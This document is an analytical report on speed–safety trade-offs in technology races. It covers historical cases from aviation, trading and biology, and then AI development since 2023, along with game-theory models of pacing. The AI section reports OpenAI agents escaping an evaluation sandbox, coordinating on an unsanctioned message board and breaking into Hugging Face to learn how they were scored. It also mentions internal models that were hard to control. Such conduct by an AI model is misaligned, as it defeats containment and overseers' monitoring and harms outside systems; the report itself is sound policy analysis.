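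Boeing's engineers had raised the relevant concerns, including the reliance on a single sensor, so the error was partly a failure to pass on information. Incentives within Boeing also differed from those of the company as a whole. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave the chief engineer restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule, years before the crashes cost the company anything. A model that treats a firm as one player leaves out both problems.

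The FAA also misjudged the risk. After the first crash, it estimated that MCAS, if left unchanged, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or about one every two or three years once some 4,800 aircraft were flying. Fewer than 400 were flying at the time, so the estimate implied a 1 to 1.5 percent chance of another crash within the next four and a half months. A second crash did occur in that period, which suggests that the true hazard rate was much higher.

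### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 1,000 points and recovered within the hour. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the official investigation found that one investor's computer program triggered the crash. The program was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion. These contracts are a type of bet on the future level of the American stock market. The program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

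High volume normally means that there are plenty of buyers. But high-speed traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought the contracts and then began passing them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Suppose that ordinary trading is 10,000 contracts a minute and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within a minute. Each contract traded in one minute then leads to 0.09*m* contracts of extra trading in the next. The tipping point, where the loop's strength reaches 1, is at an *m* of about 11. If *m* is 5, the strength is 0.45 and volume settles at about 18,000 contracts a minute. If *m* is 12, the strength is 1.08, and both volume and selling keep growing until the program runs out of contracts.

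According to the summary of the official findings reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), high-speed traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Falling prices also set off automatic sell orders, and many firms switched off their systems, which removed buyers. Then an automatic mechanism at the futures exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon rose.

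How large a role the selling program played is open to dispute. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader not mentioned in the 2010 findings, with placing large fake orders, and said these had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders.

The flash crash involved runaway feedback in the use of a technology, not in its development. Perrow would have called the market tightly coupled, and the models of late oversight fit the crash better than the race models do. High-speed trading firms do race to be slightly faster than their rivals, but the feedback loop between trading volume and selling would have worked the same way without that race.

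### Halts in weeks, records in years

During the crash of May 2010, some shares traded for as little as a cent. Five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American stock markets, approved a five-minute trading halt for any large company's shares that moved 10 percent within five minutes. In 2013, price bands began to replace these halts, and regulators lowered the fall that halts the whole market from 10 percent to 7. The 2010 crash had not reached the old limit, because the market fell only about 9 percent.

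Trading halts can cause problems of their own. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 halts, many in funds whose prices depend on other shares, and traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth.

Finding out who had traded what took far longer. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* quotes Senator Ted Kaufman as complaining that "We don't have a black box on our markets." On 26 May 2010, according to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the commission proposed a complete record of orders and trades. It published the final rule in August 2012. On the fifth anniversary of the crash, Fortune (2015) reported that the ten organisations in charge had not yet chosen a company to build the system. In April 2016 the plan was still out for public comment, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC renews push for stock-tracking system to find causes of market disruptions*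 (2016). Brokers began sending data in June 2020, ten years after the crash. The record is now running, but WatersTechnology's *The Consolidated Audit Trail faces an uncertain fate* describes renewed pressure from politicians and exchanges to weaken it.

The trading halts came quickly because the price alone triggers them, so nobody has to agree on why it is falling. A modeller should therefore estimate separate delays for stopping a process and for understanding it.

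### Knight Capital

In late July 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital began installing new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to launch on 1 August. The SEC had approved the programme only about four weeks before the launch. When the software went into use on 1 August, a mistake in the installation reactivated old code. Courthouse News reports that Knight's computers sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It took 45 minutes to stop them. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the loss pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

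The SEC found that one of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. As at Boeing, the delay was in interpreting the information.

A rule adopted in 2010 already required firms to control such risks, and Knight's $12 million fine was the first under it, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. The fine was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost. Making developers pay for their accidents is a common remedy in models with a hazard externality, but Knight already bore most of the losses from this one.

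### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that some of the experiments might spread disease. Berg had already postponed one of his own. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause.

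In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk, and to keep holding back the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules in June 1976. ORF Middle East credits the meeting with influencing both these rules and the laboratory safety levels now used worldwide. The NIH rules have lasted for half a century, with many revisions. The agency's *Request for Comment*, published in August 2026, proposed a replacement that would cover all biological hazards.

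This is close to a stag hunt in which the players coordinated on restraint. Few laboratories could do the work, they knew each other, and many depended on the same funder. The pause was also short and led to a meeting that could end it, so waiting delayed a laboratory's work by only months.

Scientists found it harder to hold back as the potential rewards grew. In 1977 a team in San Francisco was racing one at Harvard to clone the rat insulin gene, and it used a biological material before the NIH had certified it. The team said it had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, when no harm had appeared. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can pause their research for a while, but it doesn't show that the pause prevented a disaster.

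### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two groups, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, each reported making a bird-flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. They said this would help the world prepare for a pandemic. Critics feared an accident or misuse. An American advisory board reviewed the work only when it was ready for publication, and asked the journals to leave out details. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, which ended up lasting a year. Meanwhile, the board changed its mind after seeing revised versions of the papers, and both were published in full.

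In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the United States paused funding for research that might make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review, which examined only a handful of projects. A broader policy followed in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, that policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

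The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after it was due. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven listed ways and could seriously damage society. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the NIH called the policy the first explicit prohibition. The policy does not cover privately funded research, and extending it to that research would need further legal action.

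The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban's broad definitions will make it harder to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation worry about the vague wording. The ban was due to start in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, and an earlier suspension of possibly dangerous projects stays in force until funding agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews.

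The policy shares a weakness with aircraft certification, because researchers first declare whether their own work is dangerous. An independent board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations of no danger each year. Researchers who discover that their work has become dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours, which could shorten the oversight delay if they recognise the problem and report it honestly. Researchers who break the rules can lose up to five years of federal funding.

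That penalty is tiny compared with the possible harm. Suppose a project is worth $10 million a year to society and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The project does more harm than good if it adds more than one in a million to the yearly chance of a pandemic. A laboratory could not pay for such a disaster, so, unlike Boeing, it ignores nearly all the danger unless its staff care about other people or a funder intervenes. Experts' estimates of the probability differ by far more than a factor of ten, and experts also disagree about the benefits, which helps explain why the rules kept changing for 15 years.

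### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life exist in nature in only one of two mirror-image forms. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to efforts to create them and published a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. They feared that such bacteria could escape the usual checks on a species and spread uncontrollably. They wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans", as quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

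Some of the signers had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be trying to create it now, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, and two American foundations have said they will not fund the work, according to ECOticias. The American policy of July 2026 classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot pay for it.

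Collingridge thought that people cannot know enough about a technology's harm while it is still easy to change. In this case, though, scientists identified a specific danger when experts estimated that the technology was still 10 to 30 years away. Acting early also helps in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where an agreement is easier to keep if it begins before anyone has passed the safety threshold.

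So far, though, researchers have given up little by holding back. Mirror-image molecules, which are not alive, may be useful as medicines, and experts warned in late 2025 that other kinds of research could bring mirror life within reach. Restraint will be harder if a laboratory has most of the necessary components and a good reason to develop the rest. One of the signers, the immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, told AAI (2025) that "Everyone needs to agree on how to proceed", because one escape could be devastating for the entire world. This is Polborn's assumption that the least careful player determines the risk. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that scientists may now be able to detect such organisms. This would help reveal a breach, though possibly only after somebody had created the organism.

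### Why some fields stopped

| Case | Prize for being first | Who bore the harm | Visibility of rivals | Oversight delay | What restored control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Airline orders | Passengers and crew; Boeing lost nearly $19 billion | High: orders and launches were public | Three years from the MCAS redesign to the grounding | Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States |
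| Automated trading | Profit from trading a fraction of a second sooner | Investors in the flash crash; mainly Knight in its own accident | Low: traders could not see who was selling, or why | Five seconds at the futures exchange after the last plunge; ten years for a record of trades | Automatic halts; Knight stopped its own system |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific credit, later profitable drugs | No known harm | High: few laboratories, in close contact | None before the pause; two more years for rules | A voluntary pause, then the funder's rules |
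| Dangerous virus research | Publications and grants | Potentially everybody | Partial: rivals may learn of work only at publication | Weeks to a voluntary pause; 15 years to a funding ban | Unsettled: private research remains outside the ban |
| Mirror bacteria | Scientific credit | Potentially everybody; no harm so far | No known rivals | None so far: the warning came first | Control not yet lost; scientists and funders held back |

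These cases do not fit the simplest speed–safety models, which predict that developers take more care when they bear more of the harm. Boeing and Knight stood to lose enormous sums and went ahead, whereas biologists, who would have borne only a tiny share of the harm from a pandemic, stopped voluntarily in 1974 and 2012. The biologists could wait without losing much, and they may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules from outside. More importantly, they were thinking about the danger, while Boeing's managers and Knight's staff did not realise how close they were to a disaster, so the size of the potential loss did little to deter them.

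Whether competitors all stop together also seems to matter. A trading halt stops everyone in that market, so nobody falls behind, and the 1974 pause applied to every laboratory. If Boeing had delayed the 737 MAX by itself, Airbus would have kept selling aircraft. Regulators could still stop Boeing because airlines cannot fly an aircraft without regulatory approval. The funders of virus research have less power, since a ban on their own funding leaves private and foreign laboratories free to continue.

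These explanations are plausible, but the cases cannot prove them. Mirror bacteria have no outcome yet, which leaves four cases. A modeller could divide these into those that stopped early and those that did not, then compare them on four features, each either present or absent. If the features were as random as coin tosses, each would have a 1 in 8 chance of matching the division perfectly, either directly or in reverse. The chance that at least one of the four would do so is 1 − (7/8)⁴, or about 41 percent, so a perfect match would be very weak evidence.

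The cases are not independent either. The researchers who paused the flu work and those who warned about mirror life knew about Asilomar, so its example may partly explain their restraint. Like nuclear weapons, all of the cases are also famous. A better test would list competitive technologies without regard to how they turned out, and record whether the developers of each had a way to stop together before anything went wrong.

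## Testing the models on AI development since 2023

The race models predict that competition makes AI companies less careful than they would be without it. Nobody can observe how OpenAI or Anthropic would behave without rivals, so a test has to use indirect evidence: how quickly the companies release AI systems, what they promise, how they respond to accidents and what reasons they give.

### Release dates and testing time

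OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. GPT-6 Astra followed after another 13 months, and GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after that. These dates are weak evidence of haste, because companies number their models as they like, and OpenAI released several other models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Research has also become faster, so a company could release models more often and still test each improvement as carefully as before.

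Testing time per unit of progress would be a better measure. Suppose a company releases two models a year, tests each for 30 days, and gains 7 points on a capability index with each release. That is about four days of testing per point. If research doubles in speed and each release gains 14 points, testing falls to about two days per point, even though each model is still tested for 30 days. A modeller could easily attribute this decline to competition when it comes from the technology's own acceleration.

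Some direct evidence also comes from 2025 reports, mentioned by The Decoder, that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A model of speed and safety predicts this change. But by then OpenAI's procedures included automated tests, which can shorten a review without making it worse.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem", in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one developer paused while others carried on without strong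 safeguards. The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was responding to what it expected its rivals to do.

An appendix keeps some promises to delay, which depend on what competitors are doing:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
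| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close and at least one has weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

The last row covers the situation that the other three leave out. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it has not promised to pause in that situation.

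The first commitment resembles the leader's behaviour in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a larger lead allows more safety. The second is a stag hunter's strategy of being careful if everyone else is. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would want to abandon caution when everyone else was careful, so if the policy describes Anthropic's preferences accurately, the company does not see itself in a prisoner's dilemma. But the second commitment's condition is hard to meet because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. With five competitors and an independent 80 percent chance of getting such evidence about each, the chance of getting it about all five is 33 percent.

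Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition. Its announcement described its capability thresholds as ambiguous in practice, because its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge but this did not prove that the risk was high. The company also described the political climate as anti-regulatory and doubted that one company could provide some of the safeguards for more capable models, citing a security standard that RAND considers "currently not possible". A company without rivals would face the same technical problems, but it could wait for solutions without being overtaken. Anthropic emphasized competition more in its statements to the press. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are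 blazing ahead". According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments.

Since April 2025, a clause in OpenAI's policy has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

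The clause makes sense if, as Polborn assumes, the loosest developer determines the risk, because matching that developer then adds no danger. But the risk may add up across companies. If each company's system had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a year, five such systems would together create a risk of nearly 10 percent, even though each company could tell itself that its own step made little difference.

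Competition has also spread safety practices. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such frameworks. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Leading the industry makes this influence stronger, but he admits that it also speeds up the whole field. Competition can therefore make each model safer while leaving less time to prepare for the next one.

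### From the July break-in to the November warnings

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed regulating AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft, with compulsory tests and the power to block a release. He thought stronger measures might become necessary but did not want to propose them before the evidence justified them. By September he was arguing that companies had to slow down. He said his position had changed because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI had had a serious accident.

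The accident happened in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

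The break-in fits the models of late oversight well, since the victim noticed the problem before the supervisor did. It is weaker evidence about racing, because METR's findings cover what the agents did and do not establish that haste caused the accident. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Shared competitive pressure could explain that, but so could a shared technical problem that would also have affected a company without rivals.

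On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down. Nolan quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers and said they wanted the option of slowing down later.

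On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming model, Astra, and that it was pausing some work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). Its new monitoring uses about 20 percent more computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level and would need stronger safeguards, and by 11 September it had launched the model.

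The heads of rival companies then called for restraint together. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted the view that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google's AI work had agreed with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

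Amodei's plan has three steps. The first, giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. The second would limit the pace of progress and needs coordination within the industry, and the third is coordination between governments. Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). But on 21 September OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared global standards and also listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals.

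On 29 September AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines make compliance easier to check than it would be with a general statement, but they don't show how the accord's terms would affect a race.

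France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

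On 24 November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that danger comes only from deployed capabilities, so applying its model to this case would require counting internal use as a form of deployment.

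Amodei and OpenAI both published new proposals at the end of November. Amodei asked for legislation including "speed limits" to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that OpenAI did not mention government involvement. OpenAI had suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist accepted that this measure is hard to compare between companies.

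OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September, after a series of security incidents, and that the pause had set it back against competitors. Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next frontier model by six weeks and said that no accident had prompted the delay.

### What the models predicted

| Prediction | Evidence | How well it fits |
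|---|---|---|
| If going fast is best whatever rivals do, no company slows down alone | OpenAI's pauses in August and September; Anthropic's six-week delay | Poorly, though the pauses were limited |
| If racing and pacing are both equilibria, companies that expect a race offer to slow down together but keep developing | Joint calls for pacing since July, with new models in September and November | Well, but other explanations fit too |
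| Developers take more care after they raise their estimate of the danger | OpenAI's new monitoring and Amodei's change of position after July | Well, although public pressure rose at the same time |
| Supervisors find out late | Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI understood it | Well, in one case |

The pauses are evidence against the simplest prisoner's dilemma, but they do not show that companies put safety ahead of winning. After an accident, a pause can protect a company from a second one, from lawsuits and from government action. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so it would have had other uses for chips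 from a paused training run.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because no accident forced it, but it is hard to judge how much the delay slowed progress. At the recent pace of 29 index points a year, stopping all progress for six weeks would reduce the gain by about three points. Delaying one stage of training has a smaller effect, since staff can keep improving existing models.

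There is also evidence that safety work is weakening. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Sincere offers and cheap ones

Companies have publicly supported pacing but have not agreed to slow down. A stag hunt would produce this pattern if each company doubted the others. So would a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company wants its rivals to slow down but plans to carry on itself. The pattern would also appear if the companies mainly wanted to reassure the public, attract safety-minded staff or influence the rules. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations describes the companies as seeing "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", but he also describes neither as willing to slow down without assurance about the other, which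 fits a stag hunt at least as well.

Financial incentives make insincerity plausible. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and the leading developers will have to earn a profit on their share. OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. That looks like a costly choice, although a company might also delay a sale if it expected investors to respond poorly.

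How much a company's actions should change a modeller's mind about its sincerity depends on how differently sincere and insincere companies would behave. Suppose the modeller initially thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere, meaning it would keep a pacing agreement, or insincere, meaning it only wants good publicity. If 90 percent of sincere companies and 80 percent of insincere ones would sign a public statement, a signature raises the probability of sincerity from 50 to 53 percent. If 60 percent of sincere companies and 20 percent of insincere ones would let outside evaluators publish unwelcome findings, a company's agreement to allow this raises the probability from 50 to 75 percent.

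The best evidence would come from how a company responds when a rival visibly slows down. In a stag hunt it slows down too, while in a prisoner's dilemma it takes advantage. OpenAI's August pause was public, so when its rivals started and stopped their large training runs could help distinguish between the two models. Anthropic's delay would count as a matching response only if it came after OpenAI's pause and was a reaction to it. Rivals can't respond to a pause while it is happening if the company discloses it only afterwards, as OpenAI did with its September pause.

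Company records would also help. If a company expects to keep an agreement, its records should show plans for one, such as which training runs it would give up and what evidence it would accept from rivals. They should also show its lobbyists supporting the same rules in private that its chief executive supports in public, including rules that would burden the company more than its competitors. If the records instead show managers treating pacing as a message for investors or regulators, the public relations explanation becomes much stronger. Outside auditors could collect some of this evidence, but Mills reports that critics distrust evaluators with close ties to the industry.

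### Critics of the race picture

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right, a modeller should often compare the oversight delay with the time organisations take to adopt a system, which may be years, rather than with the doubling time of a benchmark score. This argument is strongest for effects on jobs and public services. It is less reassuring about accidents like the one in July, which happened during a developer's own testing and did not depend on anyone adopting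 the technology.

Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology, objects to the word "race". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that military spending on AI was too small and grew too slowly to count as an arms race. But he still feared that countries would cut testing short to field systems before their rivals did. He therefore rejected the escalation model for military AI and accepted something like the model of speed and safety. His argument about spending covered only armed forces, so the enormous commercial investment since then does not refute it.

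In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it can start one and discourage cooperation on safety. In one of the earlier stag hunt examples, a side preferred to pause only if it was at least 44 percent sure that its rival would. A speech that lowered its confidence from 50 to 40 percent would make it race, even though neither side's aims or abilities had changed. The rival would then face a real competitor and have a reason to race too. Trump's message in September, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", is the kind of statement that worries these critics. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know what Chinese officials and companies believed before and after it.

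Recent steps by Chinese developers do not look like a race without regard for safety. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Tencent published an 81-page account of its latest model with independent evaluations of extreme risks. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its model could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of one of its models. This is a recent change. Thorbecke, discussing Chinese companies, cites an analysis of 857 model releases up to mid-September, in which only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer. Publishing a safety report is also easier than delaying a release, so these steps show growing attention to safety but are little evidence of whether the companies would slow down.

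Other critics see the slowdown proposals as a way for leading companies to protect themselves. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". Whether it does depends on the rule. A limit on the most capable models mainly restrains the leaders and lets others catch up. A compulsory audit favours the leaders if it costs every company about the same. A $20 million audit would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, and 20 percent from one that earns $100 million. Anthropic's policy asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, so its lobbying on exemptions would be a fair test of Trent's suspicion. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman also warns against concentrating AI in a few hands, though he runs one of the companies that would control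 it.

Some advocates of pacing also accept the objection that a slowdown would help China. Amodei, for example, wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking cooperation on safety. How much a slowdown would hurt the leader depends on the size of the lead and on where the follower's progress comes from. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and halve their speed for a year. If Chinese companies keep their pace, the lead shrinks to two months. If half of Chinese progress comes from copying American advances, Chinese companies slow by a quarter, and the lead is still five months at the end of the year.

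## Using a model to judge a remedy

Audits, speed limits, pledges and outside evaluators all aim to make AI development safer, but they act on different causes, and one that works in one kind of race may do nothing in another. A modeller can judge a remedy in four steps:

1. Find out which force drives the race, such as impatience, a prize for coming first, or danger that falls on others.
2. Ask which of these forces the remedy removes or weakens.
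3. Let the rivals respond, because they may undo part of the effect.
4. Change the doubtful numbers and see whether the conclusion survives.

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) is a useful example because it quantifies each force and applies the same model to several remedies.

### What a month of delay is worth

Three identical AI companies, or labs, go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months.

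If any lab's AI causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything. Otherwise each keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3*B*. A lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize.

In the model, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent, but delay also prolongs exposure to state hazard. When the three labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, one more month of delay by all of them lowers cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percent. The extra safety knowledge removes 10.8 percent, and the longer exposure adds back about 2.6 percent. The extra month lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 73 percent.

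A lab that delays alone gets only a third of that reduction, about 2.75 percent. It loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money arrives later, and another 2.5 percent because its chance of winning the prize falls by 1.7 percentage points. The total loss equals the gain, so no lab wants to change its speed, and racing is a Nash equilibrium.

Gan multiplies the lab's loss by three to compare it with the hazard for the whole industry, and calls the result a hurdle. A lab accepts another month of delay only if a month's delay by everyone would lower cumulative hazard by more than this hurdle. The hurdle consists of 0.25 percent for discounting, 0.50 percent for the hazard externality and 7.5 percent for the contest over the prize. Under a common rule that binds every lab, the hurdle is only 0.25 percent, because the rule accounts for all the hazard and leaves each lab's odds of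 winning unchanged.

| Forces at work | Hurdle, percent a month | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, externality and contest (racing) | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Discounting and contest | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Discounting and externality | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Discounting only (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

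A research share of 0.06 percent nearly halts research at first, but computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end that share is more than the lab's entire computing power at the start. With a fixed supply of chips, research at that share would take about 76 years. The result therefore depends on chip production continuing to double every six months for almost six years.

A delay of more than four years may also be politically impossible. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best version of it sets the research share at 7.7 percent. The takeoff period then lasts 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent. The first year of delay lowers that chance by 28 percentage points and the next 39 months lower it by another 41, so a short delay reduces risk more per month than a long one.

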